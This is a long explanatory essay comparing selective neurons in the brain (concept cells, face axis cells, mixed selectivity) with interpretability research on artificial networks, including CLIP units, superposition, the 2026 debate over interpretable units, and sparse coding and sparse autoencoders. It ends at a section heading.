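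$$f(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

If a neuron responds to one of 100 pictures, the curve peaks at 1%; if it responds to none, the curve peaks at zero, but values around 1% remain plausible. Because one unresponsive neuron is weak evidence, Waydo and colleagues extended the calculation to all the neurons recorded together in a session. Across 1,425 signals from 34 sessions, their mean estimate was 0.54%, and they thought the true value most likely lay between 0.2% and 1%.

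The medial temporal lobes contain on the order of a billion neurons, and a typical stimulus would activate about 5 million of them, or 0.5%. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The Jennifer Aniston neuron presumably also responded to dozens of subjects that the experimenters didn't show.

The 0.54% estimate predicts 15.9 responsive signals in an average session, twice the 7.9 that the researchers found, although it gets the number of effective pictures about right. This suggests that some neurons respond to many more things than others, whereas the calculation assumes they are all alike. The estimate would also be too high because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent, and because the pictures were of people and places the patients already knew.

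Waydo and colleagues also suggest how neurons could still be highly specific. The neurons might represent only what is recent or familiar, which could be a few hundred things instead of tens of thousands. Each neuron might then respond to only one or a few of them. Even so, millions of neurons would respond to each thing, so a concept would not be represented by just one neuron.

### Names, pronouns and word meanings

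In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) argue that neurons in the medial temporal lobe mostly do not represent sensory detail, which would suit a role in memory. On their account, remembering a person fully also requires the cortex, which represents the details of a face or voice.

More recent recordings have moved from pictures to language. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024), Dijksterhuis and colleagues recorded from patients as they read. Neurons that responded to a particular noun became active again when a later pronoun referred to it. A neuron that responds to a certain woman can therefore respond to the word "she", but only when "she" refers to that woman, so a list of the words that excite the neuron would describe it poorly.

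In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (2024), Jamali and colleagues recorded from the left prefrontal cortex, outside the memory system, while people listened to sentences. They found neurons that responded selectively to words with related meanings. The responses depended on a word's meaning in its sentence and not on its sound, so the same sound could excite a neuron in one sentence and not in another. This makes it harder to give a neuron a fixed label. The finding also extends the evidence for selective neurons beyond famous faces, though these neurons are tuned to broad kinds of meaning instead of one individual.

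### Multimodal units in CLIP

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the half of the model that processes images and found units that closely resembled concept cells. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him and to an image of the word "spider".

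They found these units partly by looking at the natural and artificial images that excited each one most, as in the earlier work on image classifiers. They also made images of English words to see which words each unit responded to. In a random sample of 50 units from one late layer, they judged 76% to be interpretable and another 18% to be polysemantic but with recognisable parts. They made these judgements themselves, and with only 50 units, the interpretable share could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

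Goh and colleagues studied a few units much more carefully, including one for Donald Trump, the only person with a unit in every CLIP model they examined. They labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of those with the highest activations were related to Trump. Photographs of his vice-president Mike Pence produced weaker activation, and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. produced negative activation. A unit that responded to "Ghana" more than to any other word was less consistent, and looking only at its top images would miss its more common responses. Flags and country names activated it most, but its far more frequent moderate activations mostly tracked people's ethnicity.

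The model also recognises many things for which it has no unit, so finding a unit for one concept is no reason to expect one for another. It uses combinations of units to represent most of the people it can identify. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often identify photographs of San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, although nobody could find a San Francisco unit or a neat combination of units such as "California" and "city".

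Because the units respond to text in images, Goh and colleagues suspected that they could mislead the model by writing on things. They pasted eight copies of a word onto each of 1,000 test images, changing around 7–8% of the pixels. With "trash", the model classified 95.4% of the images as waste containers. "Meow" turned 46.5% into Siamese cats, and dollar signs turned 36.4% into piggy banks. A handwritten note was enough to make an apple an iPod. (More carefully worded label options reduced this kind of error, so the model had apparently not lost the information that there was an apple.)

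Goh and colleagues chose the three pasted texts by looking at what excited particular units, so the descriptions of those units led to a correct prediction about the whole model. But the attacks don't show that any one unit was responsible, because a pasted word changes the activations of many units at once. Goh and colleagues also found other effective words, such as "pizza", just by trying the names of the categories. The comparison with concept cells is limited too, because CLIP was trained to connect pictures with words, whereas a patient who sees the name "Halle Berry" does not mistake the letters for her face.

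### Face cells that measure a position

The Trump unit's response peaks for Trump and is weaker for his associates. A neuron can seem just as selective without having a peak. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) found such neurons in macaques, in patches of the temporal lobe that respond mainly to faces.

They described each face as a list of 50 numbers. Some specify shape, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth, and others specify appearance, the texture that remains once shape is taken out. According to Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code*, they then showed 2,000 such faces to two monkeys and recorded from 205 neurons. A neuron's firing rate $r$ was close to a weighted sum of the numbers $f_i$ that describe the face:

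$$r = c_1f_1 + c_2f_2 + \dots + c_{50}f_{50} + c_0$$

The weights $c_1$ to $c_{50}$ define an axis in the space of possible faces, and the neuron's rate shows how far along this axis a face lies. Suppose a neuron's rate depends on two of the numbers, with weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of 10. A face with values of 3 and 0 gives a rate of 16, and so does a very different face with values of 0 and 6. Chang and Tsao tested this prediction by constructing faces that looked drastically different but should produce the same response in a given neuron, and the neuron did respond to them in the same way. If only one of the faces shown had been far along the axis, the neuron would have looked like a detector for that person.

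One neuron can't distinguish the two faces in the example, but a second neuron with weights of 1 and −1 gives a rate of 13 for the first face and 4 for the second. With two rates and two unknowns, simple algebra recovers both numbers. Recovering 50 numbers takes at least 50 neurons with sufficiently different axes, and extra neurons help average out noise. Chang and Tsao used about 200 neurons to reconstruct the faces the monkeys had seen, and describe the decoding as precise. The code also works for faces an animal has never seen, whereas a code with a dedicated cell for each individual would not.

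In a commentary on the paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) object that it never established what a poor reconstruction would look like. They ask whether a 50-dimensional space built from pictures of round fruit would have worked about as well with the same neurons. Without that comparison, a good reconstruction is hard to interpret. They also consider the one-cell-per-face theory a straw man, since researchers had proposed population codes for faces decades earlier.

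A newer study from Tsao's laboratory found that a neuron's axis can change during its response to a picture. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed three macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects and worked out each neuron's axis in 20-millisecond windows. At first, the axis for faces matched the one for objects and pointed towards faces in general, as it would in a face detector. About 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, many neurons switched axes. In one face patch, 62% clearly reversed direction along the two main dimensions of object space, and the population became sensitive to finer details that distinguish one face from another. The same neuron therefore helps detect a face and, moments later, helps distinguish it from other faces, but averaging over the whole response blurs these two roles.

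These findings do not show that the Jennifer Aniston neuron was an axis cell. It was in a different part of the brain, and sensitivity to facial shape would not make a neuron fire for a written name. According to *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024), earlier work had tested the axis code only with unfamiliar faces.

### What a selective response supports

An observer can use the activity of a selective neuron or unit to judge whether a certain stimulus is present, at least among the stimuli shown and in the time window measured. Among the 87 pictures the patient saw, the Aniston neuron's activity perfectly separated the photographs of her alone from all the others, but an observer relying on it would have missed her in the ones with Brad Pitt. Selectivity alone doesn't establish how the neuron would respond to other pictures, how many other neurons respond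 to Aniston, or whether the brain needs this one to recognise her.

Some evidence suggests that concept cells are not needed to perceive images. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe, where concept cells are found, on both sides of the brain generally still perceive images normally. The evidence on whether face cells are needed to perceive faces is mixed. Rossion and Taubert cite a study in which removing a region rich in face cells from both sides of monkeys' brains barely affected their recognition of individual faces but severely impaired their ability to judge where another animal was looking. Shi and colleagues, however, cite work in which stimulating face patches distorted how faces looked but not how other objects looked.

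In artificial networks, researchers can change the selective units directly. Schwettmann (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers*, gave images to a language model that had learned only from text. The vectors representing an image at the input had no interpretable meaning, and the model translated the image into language internally. Some of its units responded to particular image content, and changing their activations could remove the corresponding concepts from the model's captions.

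## The unit that responded to cats and cars

Some units in InceptionV1 were harder to interpret than the curve detectors. One in a late layer, labelled 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues presented it as a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things.

Units like 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars, are a serious obstacle to the circuits proposal, because it depends on interpreting the weights between units. A strong positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector makes sense as one step of an algorithm. But the same weight from 4e:55 could be there because of cats, cars or both, and the weight alone isn't enough to tell which.

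Olah and colleagues also described a circuit that seemed to show how the mixtures arose. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature appeared to spread over several units that otherwise detect dogs. Since training had already produced a clean car unit, they doubted the mixing was an accident. They thought the mixing saved room in the network, and called it superposition.

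### Neurons tuned to combinations

Long before this, neuroscientists had found that many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, respond to mixtures of the different things a task involves. They call this mixed selectivity. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) asked whether these mixed responses were useful.

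The analysis used recordings from monkeys doing a memory task. On each trial, the monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both and their order. In recognition blocks, it then saw a second sequence and had to indicate whether the two sequences matched. In recall blocks, it then saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two kinds of test make 24 conditions. A typical mixed neuron might fire for a particular object only when it came second in a recall block.

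Rigotti and colleagues then removed the kind of tuning that neuroscientists usually look for. They altered each neuron's recorded activity so that, for example, its average firing rate was the same in recognition and recall. They could still decode the type of test from the population's activity.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose neuron P fires for object A during recall and for object B during recognition, and stays silent in the other two cases. Averaged over objects, P fires equally in both kinds of test, so it has no preference between them. Neuron Q fires for object A in both tests. If both neurons fire, the monkey has seen A and the test is recall. If only P fires, the monkey has seen B and the test is recognition. A researcher who listed each neuron's average preference would conclude that neither carried any information about the test.

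Mixed neurons also extend what a simple downstream cell can do. Treat that cell as a linear readout, which adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the sum passes a threshold $\theta$. Let $T$ be 1 in recall and 0 in recognition, let $O$ be 1 for object A and 0 for B, and suppose the cell should fire when exactly one of the two is 1. If its only inputs are one neuron for $T$ and one for $O$, the weights must satisfy

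$$w_T > \theta,\qquad w_O > \theta,\qquad w_T + w_O \le \theta,\qquad 0 \le \theta$$

The first two conditions make the sum of the weights larger than $2\theta$, and the third requires it to be no larger than $\theta$, which is impossible when $\theta$ is zero or positive. Adding a neuron that fires only for the combination, $M = T \times O$, solves the problem, because $T + O - 2M$ is 1 in exactly the right cases. The added neuron has to mix $T$ and $O$ nonlinearly, because if its rate were just their sum, any weighted sum that included it would still be a weighted sum of $T$ and $O$.

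There are 16 ways to sort the four cases into "fire" and "don't fire". The two pure neurons allow 14 of them, and the mixed neuron adds the other two. The gain is small here but grows quickly with the number of conditions. With 24 conditions there are $2^{24}$ ways (about 16.8 million), and a population allows all of them only if its activity patterns vary in enough independent directions. Rigotti and colleagues estimated the number of independent directions, called the dimensionality, by testing how many of the sortings a linear readout could learn.

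Dimensionality was high when the monkeys answered correctly and collapsed when they made mistakes. The objects could still be decoded on error trials, so the monkeys' neurons apparently kept the right information but lost much of the nonlinear mixing. This result links the mixing to behaviour, which most studies of tuning don't do. The link is only a correlation, however, because nobody removed the mixing to see whether errors followed.

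Superposition, the proposed explanation for 4e:55, is nearly the opposite of the explanation for mixing in these neurons, which is a reason not to treat the unit as their artificial version. The monkeys' task had a handful of variables and the cortex had an enormous number of neurons, so mixing spread a little information over many dimensions. Superposition is supposed to arise when a network has too many features for its units.

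### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show the idea completely. Its input is a list $x$ of $n$ features, most of them zero at any moment. The network squeezes the list into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then tries to restore the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b)$$

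Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature in the smaller space. The model uses the same directions to read the features back out, so how strongly one feature interferes with another depends on how much their directions overlap. Training adjusts $W$ and the constants $b$ to reduce the squared error $\sum_i I_i(x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance the researchers assigned to feature $i$.

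For five features in two dimensions, the best even arrangement is a pentagon, with directions 72 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, so each feature overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the two on the far side. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the readout before the ReLU is 1 for feature 1 but 0.31 for features 2 and 5, which are absent. Adding a constant of −0.31 brings those two to zero, and the ReLU sets the negative readouts for features 3 and 4 to zero.

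| Features present | Readout of features 1 to 5 | After the constant and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the threshold removes all the interference but also weakens that feature's signal. Training can restore the signal by making the directions about 1.2 times as long and the constant −0.45. The network also recovers two neighbouring features when they are present together. But if features 1 and 3 are present, it outputs neither of them and instead outputs feature 2, which is absent. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular explainer, illustrates the same failure with a pair of units that might register "dog" and "heart" together as "apple".

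The scheme is therefore worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five is present in 10% of inputs, two or more occur together in about 8% of inputs. If each is present in 1%, that falls to 0.1%. Elhage and colleagues trained a network on five features and found that it represented more of them when they were rarer. When features were common, it kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five in the pentagon arrangement.

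The crowding would be less severe in a large model than it is in two dimensions. Random directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions typically overlap by only about $1/\sqrt{1600}$, or 0.025, so many thousands of features could share the space with little interference between any two. But the interference adds up, and with 100 other features present at once, the total would typically be about ten times larger, or 0.25.

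The researchers supplied the features in this experiment and made them rare and independent. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, and under what conditions. The toy model cannot establish whether InceptionV1 or a language model contains superposition.

### When a single unit is worth looking at

If feature 1 lies along the axis of the toy network's first hidden unit, that unit's activation is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for the other two. It looks thoroughly polysemantic. But the unit is also arbitrary. Rotate the whole pentagon by any angle $R$ and the network computes exactly the same outputs, because

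$$(RW)^{\mathsf T}(RW) = W^{\mathsf T}R^{\mathsf T}RW = W^{\mathsf T}W$$

After the rotation, the first unit has a different mixture of meanings, but nothing else about the network has changed. The puzzle of what that unit "means" therefore comes from the choice of coordinates rather than from the network. The same is roughly true of a transformer's residual stream, though quirks of training make some of its coordinates unusual in practice.

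Applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately breaks the symmetry. Suppose two units receive sums of 3 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 3 and 0, and a quarter turn then gives 0 and 3. Making the quarter turn first gives 1 and 3, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, rotating the units changes the computation, and their axes are therefore called privileged. The units in InceptionV1 and in a transformer's feed-forward layers have privileged axes for this reason.

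A privileged axis is a reason to look at single units, but it doesn't guarantee that they will make sense. A unit that makes no sense doesn't prove superposition either. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways a network can have polysemantic units without superposition. The simplest is that the network has plenty of room for its features, but they don't line up with the units. With two features and two units, for instance, the first unit could respond to cat plus car and the second to cat minus car. Both units are polysemantic, but the features are at right angles, so there is no superposition. The network could also represent features nonlinearly, or build representations by composition without having separate features at all.

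A comment under the same post raises the possibility that the unit has one meaning but the investigator lacks the concept for it. Someone who had never heard of entropy might find a unit that tracked it, notice that its activation rose with temperature and when two gases mixed, and call it polysemantic.

### A V-shape

Nick Cammarata helped find the car circuit in 2019 and co-wrote *Zoom In*. On 15 October 2026 he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on the website of Goodfire, the interpretability company where he works. He argues that he and most of the field misread the evidence for superposition. He calls the essay informal and its claim a working hypothesis.

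He reports that he looked again at the familiar grid of cats and cars for unit 4e:55, spent a few seconds wondering what they might have in common, and saw a V. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does a car photographed from the front at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the unit also fires for fox faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes inhibit it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they share.

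The pool tables help his case, because nobody would have predicted them from "cats and cars". But the revision matters too, because if the unit responds much more to a cat's face than to a plain drawn V, "V-shape" is too broad a description of when it fires. It describes only what the images that activate the unit most have in common. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred units of this kind, each responding to a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share.

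Cammarata's objection to the car circuit is more damaging to superposition. If the car feature is stored among the dog units, some later unit has to add up their activations so as to recover "car" and cancel "dog", as $W^{\mathsf T}$ does in the toy model. Cammarata found that no later unit combines them this way. He also knows of no other published circuit with this structure, and the original was the only one he and Olah ever showed.

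He then retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the units in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99–100% were in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that units in the smallest versions covered coarser categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car, and that in larger versions these split into units for specific cars. This doesn't fit the idea that networks pack unrelated things together when they are short of room, which predicts the most mixing in the smallest versions.

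This is a good experiment because the two explanations predict different results. However, it relies on Cammarata's own judgement of what is legible, and it may carry over poorly to language. A language model must handle a huge number of names and facts that rarely occur together, and the toy model packed in the most features under those conditions.

### How a unit grows

Cammarata proposes replacing superposition with recursive generalization, in which a unit starts with one function and develops related ones during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. One unit in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished unit would call the mixture arbitrary. The idea goes back to a little-noticed passage in the 2021 paper on CLIP's units, which he co-wrote before he had watched units develop.

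Some units seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things only because the investigator has missed what those things have in common. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's account of a unit in a frontier model that fired mostly for "pr", but also for scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also suggested a link to "pr".

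A clever person can find a theme in almost any list. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, inadvertently illustrates this with an invented unit that fires for sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. It explains that Italy manufactures them all, although kiwifruit are grown, not manufactured. To guard against such explanations, an investigator can state the theme first and test it on new inputs, and can also apply the same procedure to random directions in the same layer. If random directions yield convincing themes nearly as often as units do, those themes are weak evidence of what the units detect.

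Better labels don't help later layers tell a unit's inputs apart. A history explains why "iy" and "do it yourself" share a unit, but a later layer receives the same number in both cases and has to use other units to distinguish them, just as it would if the pairing were arbitrary. Cammarata partly accepts this. He now thinks of units less as nouns and more as gates, which let some things through to the rest of the network and keep others out, and he regards asking whether a unit has a single meaning as "almost the wrong question". That seems a better way to think about circuits, though it makes a headline percentage of single-purpose units harder to interpret.

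### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

Press coverage of the essay focused on two numbers. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's units were interpretable. In 2026, he estimated that roughly 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a larger and much newer language model, have one main job.

The 2023 project, which Bills and colleagues described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used a demanding test. GPT-4 read passages marked with a unit's activation at each token and wrote a short label for the unit. Then, using only the label, it predicted the activation at each token of further passages. A label scored well if the predictions matched the real values. A unit could therefore fail because it responded to unrelated things, because GPT-4 had written a poor label, or because GPT-4 was bad at predicting activations from a good one. The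 figure of 1.7%, or about 5,200 units, comes from the project's most generous measure.

The 2026 audit instead counted poles, the positive and negative ends of a unit's activation. Many recent models use units that compute two weighted sums, pass one of them through a nonlinear function and multiply the results. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs push later layers in opposite directions. Cammarata judges the poles separately, so a unit that represented one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean and the two poles of a unit were independent, only 81% of units would be clean at both.

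| Audit | Model | What was judged | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 units | activations guessed from a label | about 1.7% interpretable |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | random sample of 500 units | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | poles | one main job | about 90%, plus 7% with two related jobs |

The second row is the fairest comparison with the first because it concerns the same model. With a sample of 500, chance accounts for only about four percentage points either way, so it can't explain the jump from 1.7% to 70%. Better tools and a more lenient question both contributed, but the published figures don't separate their effects. Running the 2023 test again on the same 500 units, with today's models writing the labels, could separate them.

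Cammarata acknowledges that his numbers are imprecise. The result for Qwen depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation the audit includes. A unit for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He once cut the overall figure from the essay, but restored it because early readers felt lost without one. In the sets he examined most closely, which were small, he thinks about 97% of strong responses were not arbitrary mixtures.

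A unit's weaker activations also deserve attention, because they can track something different from its strongest ones, as in CLIP's "Ghana" unit. Researchers can ignore them only if the rest of the model doesn't use them.

### The technical paper

Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested weak activations directly in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On each pass, they removed the weakest 92.2% of unit activations in its expert layers (feed-forward blocks of which the model uses only a few for each token). The model's error at predicting text rose by 2.9%. Strong activations therefore seem to account for most of what units do, although an average over ordinary text can hide failures on rare inputs, which may be the ones a safety researcher cares about.

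Tigges and colleagues also found a less subjective way to count a unit's functions. They traced which earlier units drive it on each occasion and which later units use its output, then grouped the occasions into modes by the circuit involved. Two very different texts can belong to the same mode if the unit has the same function in both. Most units had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One exception was a unit for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, and they accept that some units are polysemantic. They also ran random directions as a baseline.

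Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each unit, and the researchers tested whether it could predict the unit's behaviour. Given the description, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages in which the unit fired. This test is fairly easy, since a random passage is unlikely to mention Colorado or anywhere near it. In a harder test, the researchers deleted a unit and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way. Agents could also write text that activated a unit more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

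The simulation is the closest of these to the 2023 test, and 73% is a much stronger result than researchers would have expected then. However, it comes from a different model and from the company that published the original claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already provided independent support for part of the result. It found that feed-forward units were as sparse a basis for describing a language model's computations as the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that researchers had adopted largely because units seemed impossible to interpret.

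### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the October essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The first complaint applies less to the November paper, which uses circuits for the grouping, but someone still has to choose how similar two circuits must be to count as one.

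Nanda's other point, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that understanding part of what a unit does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because its role may depend on which other units fire with it. This would be true even if every unit had a perfect label. A unit for pointed objects could take part in a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. The example is a joke, but the monkeys' neurons lend the point some support, because the type of test could still be decoded from the population when no single neuron had any average preference for it.

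Reactions elsewhere were more extreme. Some OpenAI employees called the essay a major moment in scientific history, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded with a sceptical parable. thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that the excitement came mostly from people outside interpretability, and that people in the field, including the researcher Leo Gao, thought the work was fine. thezvi considers the result important but oversold by its admirers, and points out that the two figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% aren't directly comparable.

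Part of the disagreement may come from using "superposition" for two different places in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model near its full capacity, but not in its feed-forward units. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and she doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. Another is that a method for splitting a model's weights into working parts yielded fewer active parts in the feed-forward layers than there are units, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those layers have too few units.

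Space is also much scarcer in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 feed-forward units, and each adds its output to a stream only 1,600 numbers wide. At most 1,600 directions in that stream can be at right angles to one another, so the units' outputs have to overlap even if each unit serves only one purpose. The toy model's hidden layer, which has no nonlinear function and no privileged axes, resembles this stream much more than it resembles the layer that contained 4e:55.

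## Sparse coding in visual cortex and in language models

If many features share the 1,600 numbers of a residual stream, researchers can't find them by reading those numbers one at a time. They need a way to work out which few features are present at any moment. Most turned to a method that goes back to a 1996 model of the visual cortex. The method is open to the same doubt as that model, because a learning procedure can find structure that comes from the input and has little to do with the system under study.

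### A code for natural images

The primary visual cortex is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Its simple cells respond best to an edge or bar at a particular angle and scale, in one small part of the visual field. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether such cells would appear in a system optimized only to preserve the information in an image while using few active elements.

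They treated a small image patch $I$ as a sum of templates $\phi_i$, each multiplied by a coefficient $a_i$, its activity for that patch. The system learns by reducing the cost

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much error is acceptable in exchange for a sparser description ($\sigma$ only sets the scale). For $S$, Olshausen and Field used functions such as $\log(1+x^2)$ rather than a count of the active elements. These functions penalize spread-out activity more than concentrated activity. For example, with $\sigma = 1$, the values of $S$ add up to 2.20 for two coefficients of $\sqrt2$, compared with 1.61 for a single coefficient of 2, although the total squared activity is the same.

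Training alternates between searching for the coefficients that minimise the objective function for each patch, with the templates held fixed, and adjusting the templates slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches. Olshausen and Field took 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest, started with 192 random templates, and stopped after about 400,000 patch presentations.

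Nearly all the templates had become small, oriented edges and bars at various scales. The researchers also mapped what each element responded to by showing it single spots, as a physiologist would with a cell, and got very similar shapes. The templates matched simple cells reasonably well but not exactly. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for the cells, and were somewhat more selective for scale. Principal components, which capture only the correlations between pairs of pixels, were a much worse match. They spread across the whole patch, and most didn't resemble the receptive field of any known cortical cell.

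### Other rules that find edges

Olshausen and Field claimed that their two aims were enough to produce the main spatial properties of simple cells. This is a weaker claim than saying that the cortex optimizes for those aims, and they acknowledged that several other algorithms might give similar results.

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, showed how many others there are. They started from a general rule for changing the weights $\mathbf w$ on a cell's inputs $\mathbf x$:

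$$\Delta \mathbf{w} \propto \mathbf{x}\, f(\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x})$$

Each weight changes in proportion to its own input times a function $f$ of the cell's total input. One choice of $f$ gives a single-cell version of sparse coding. Other choices give independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals, or standard models of how synapses change. Brito and Gerstner tried ten functions on patches of natural images, and seven produced localised, oriented filters.

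The result comes mostly from the statistics of the photographs. The learning rule in effect searches for weights that maximise the average of $F(\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x})$, where $F$ is the integral of $f$. A small edge filter gives a value near zero on most patches and a very large value on a few, and this pattern produces a high average for a wide range of functions $F$. Sparse activity across the network is not needed to learn such filters.

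More precise measurements of simple cells might not settle the matter either, because the exact shapes of the filters depended more on the size of the network and the preprocessing of the images than on $f$. The cortex may also be unable to run the 1996 algorithm. Olshausen and Field thought a network could run it with local connections, but later modellers objected that each synapse would need information about the receptive fields of many distant neurons. The filters are therefore fairly weak evidence about which rule the cortex uses, although they are good evidence about what natural images contain.

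### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder applies sparse coding to the activations of a trained network. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states that if a network stores features in superposition, recovering them is equivalent to a problem Olshausen and Field studied in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). In that problem, the code has more elements than the input has dimensions.

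For an activation vector $\mathbf x$, the autoencoder computes a longer list $\mathbf f$ of mostly zero values and then a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf x}$:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

Training reduces the loss

$$L = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

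| Role | Sparse coding, 1996 | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Data | image patch $I$ | activation vector $\mathbf x$ |
| Template | $\phi_i$ | column $i$ of $W^{\text{dec}}$ |
| Activity of a template | $a_i$, positive or negative | $f_i$, zero or positive |
| Preserving information | squared error | squared error |
| Charge for activity | $\lambda\sum S(a_i/\sigma)$ | $\lambda\sum f_i$ |
| Finding the activities | a new search for each patch | one pass through the encoder |
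| Constant | none | $\mathbf b^{\text{dec}}$ |

Sparse autoencoders differ from the original sparse coding mainly in their encoder, which replaces the search for each input's activities with a single weighted sum per element. This makes it practical to process billions of activations. Researchers also have to fix the length of the decoder's columns, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty on activity by making the columns longer and the activities smaller. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activities for each input.

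The columns form a dictionary. Researchers usually call its entries "features", which assumes that they correspond to something in the network, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a network represents "blue" along the direction (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), and the activation is (3, 4). A dictionary with those two entries reconstructs it perfectly, with a sparsity penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. A single entry for "blue square" along (0.6, 0.8) also reconstructs it perfectly, but with an activity of 5 and so a penalty of 5. Training therefore favours the combined entry, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

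### From a one-layer model to the Golden Gate Bridge

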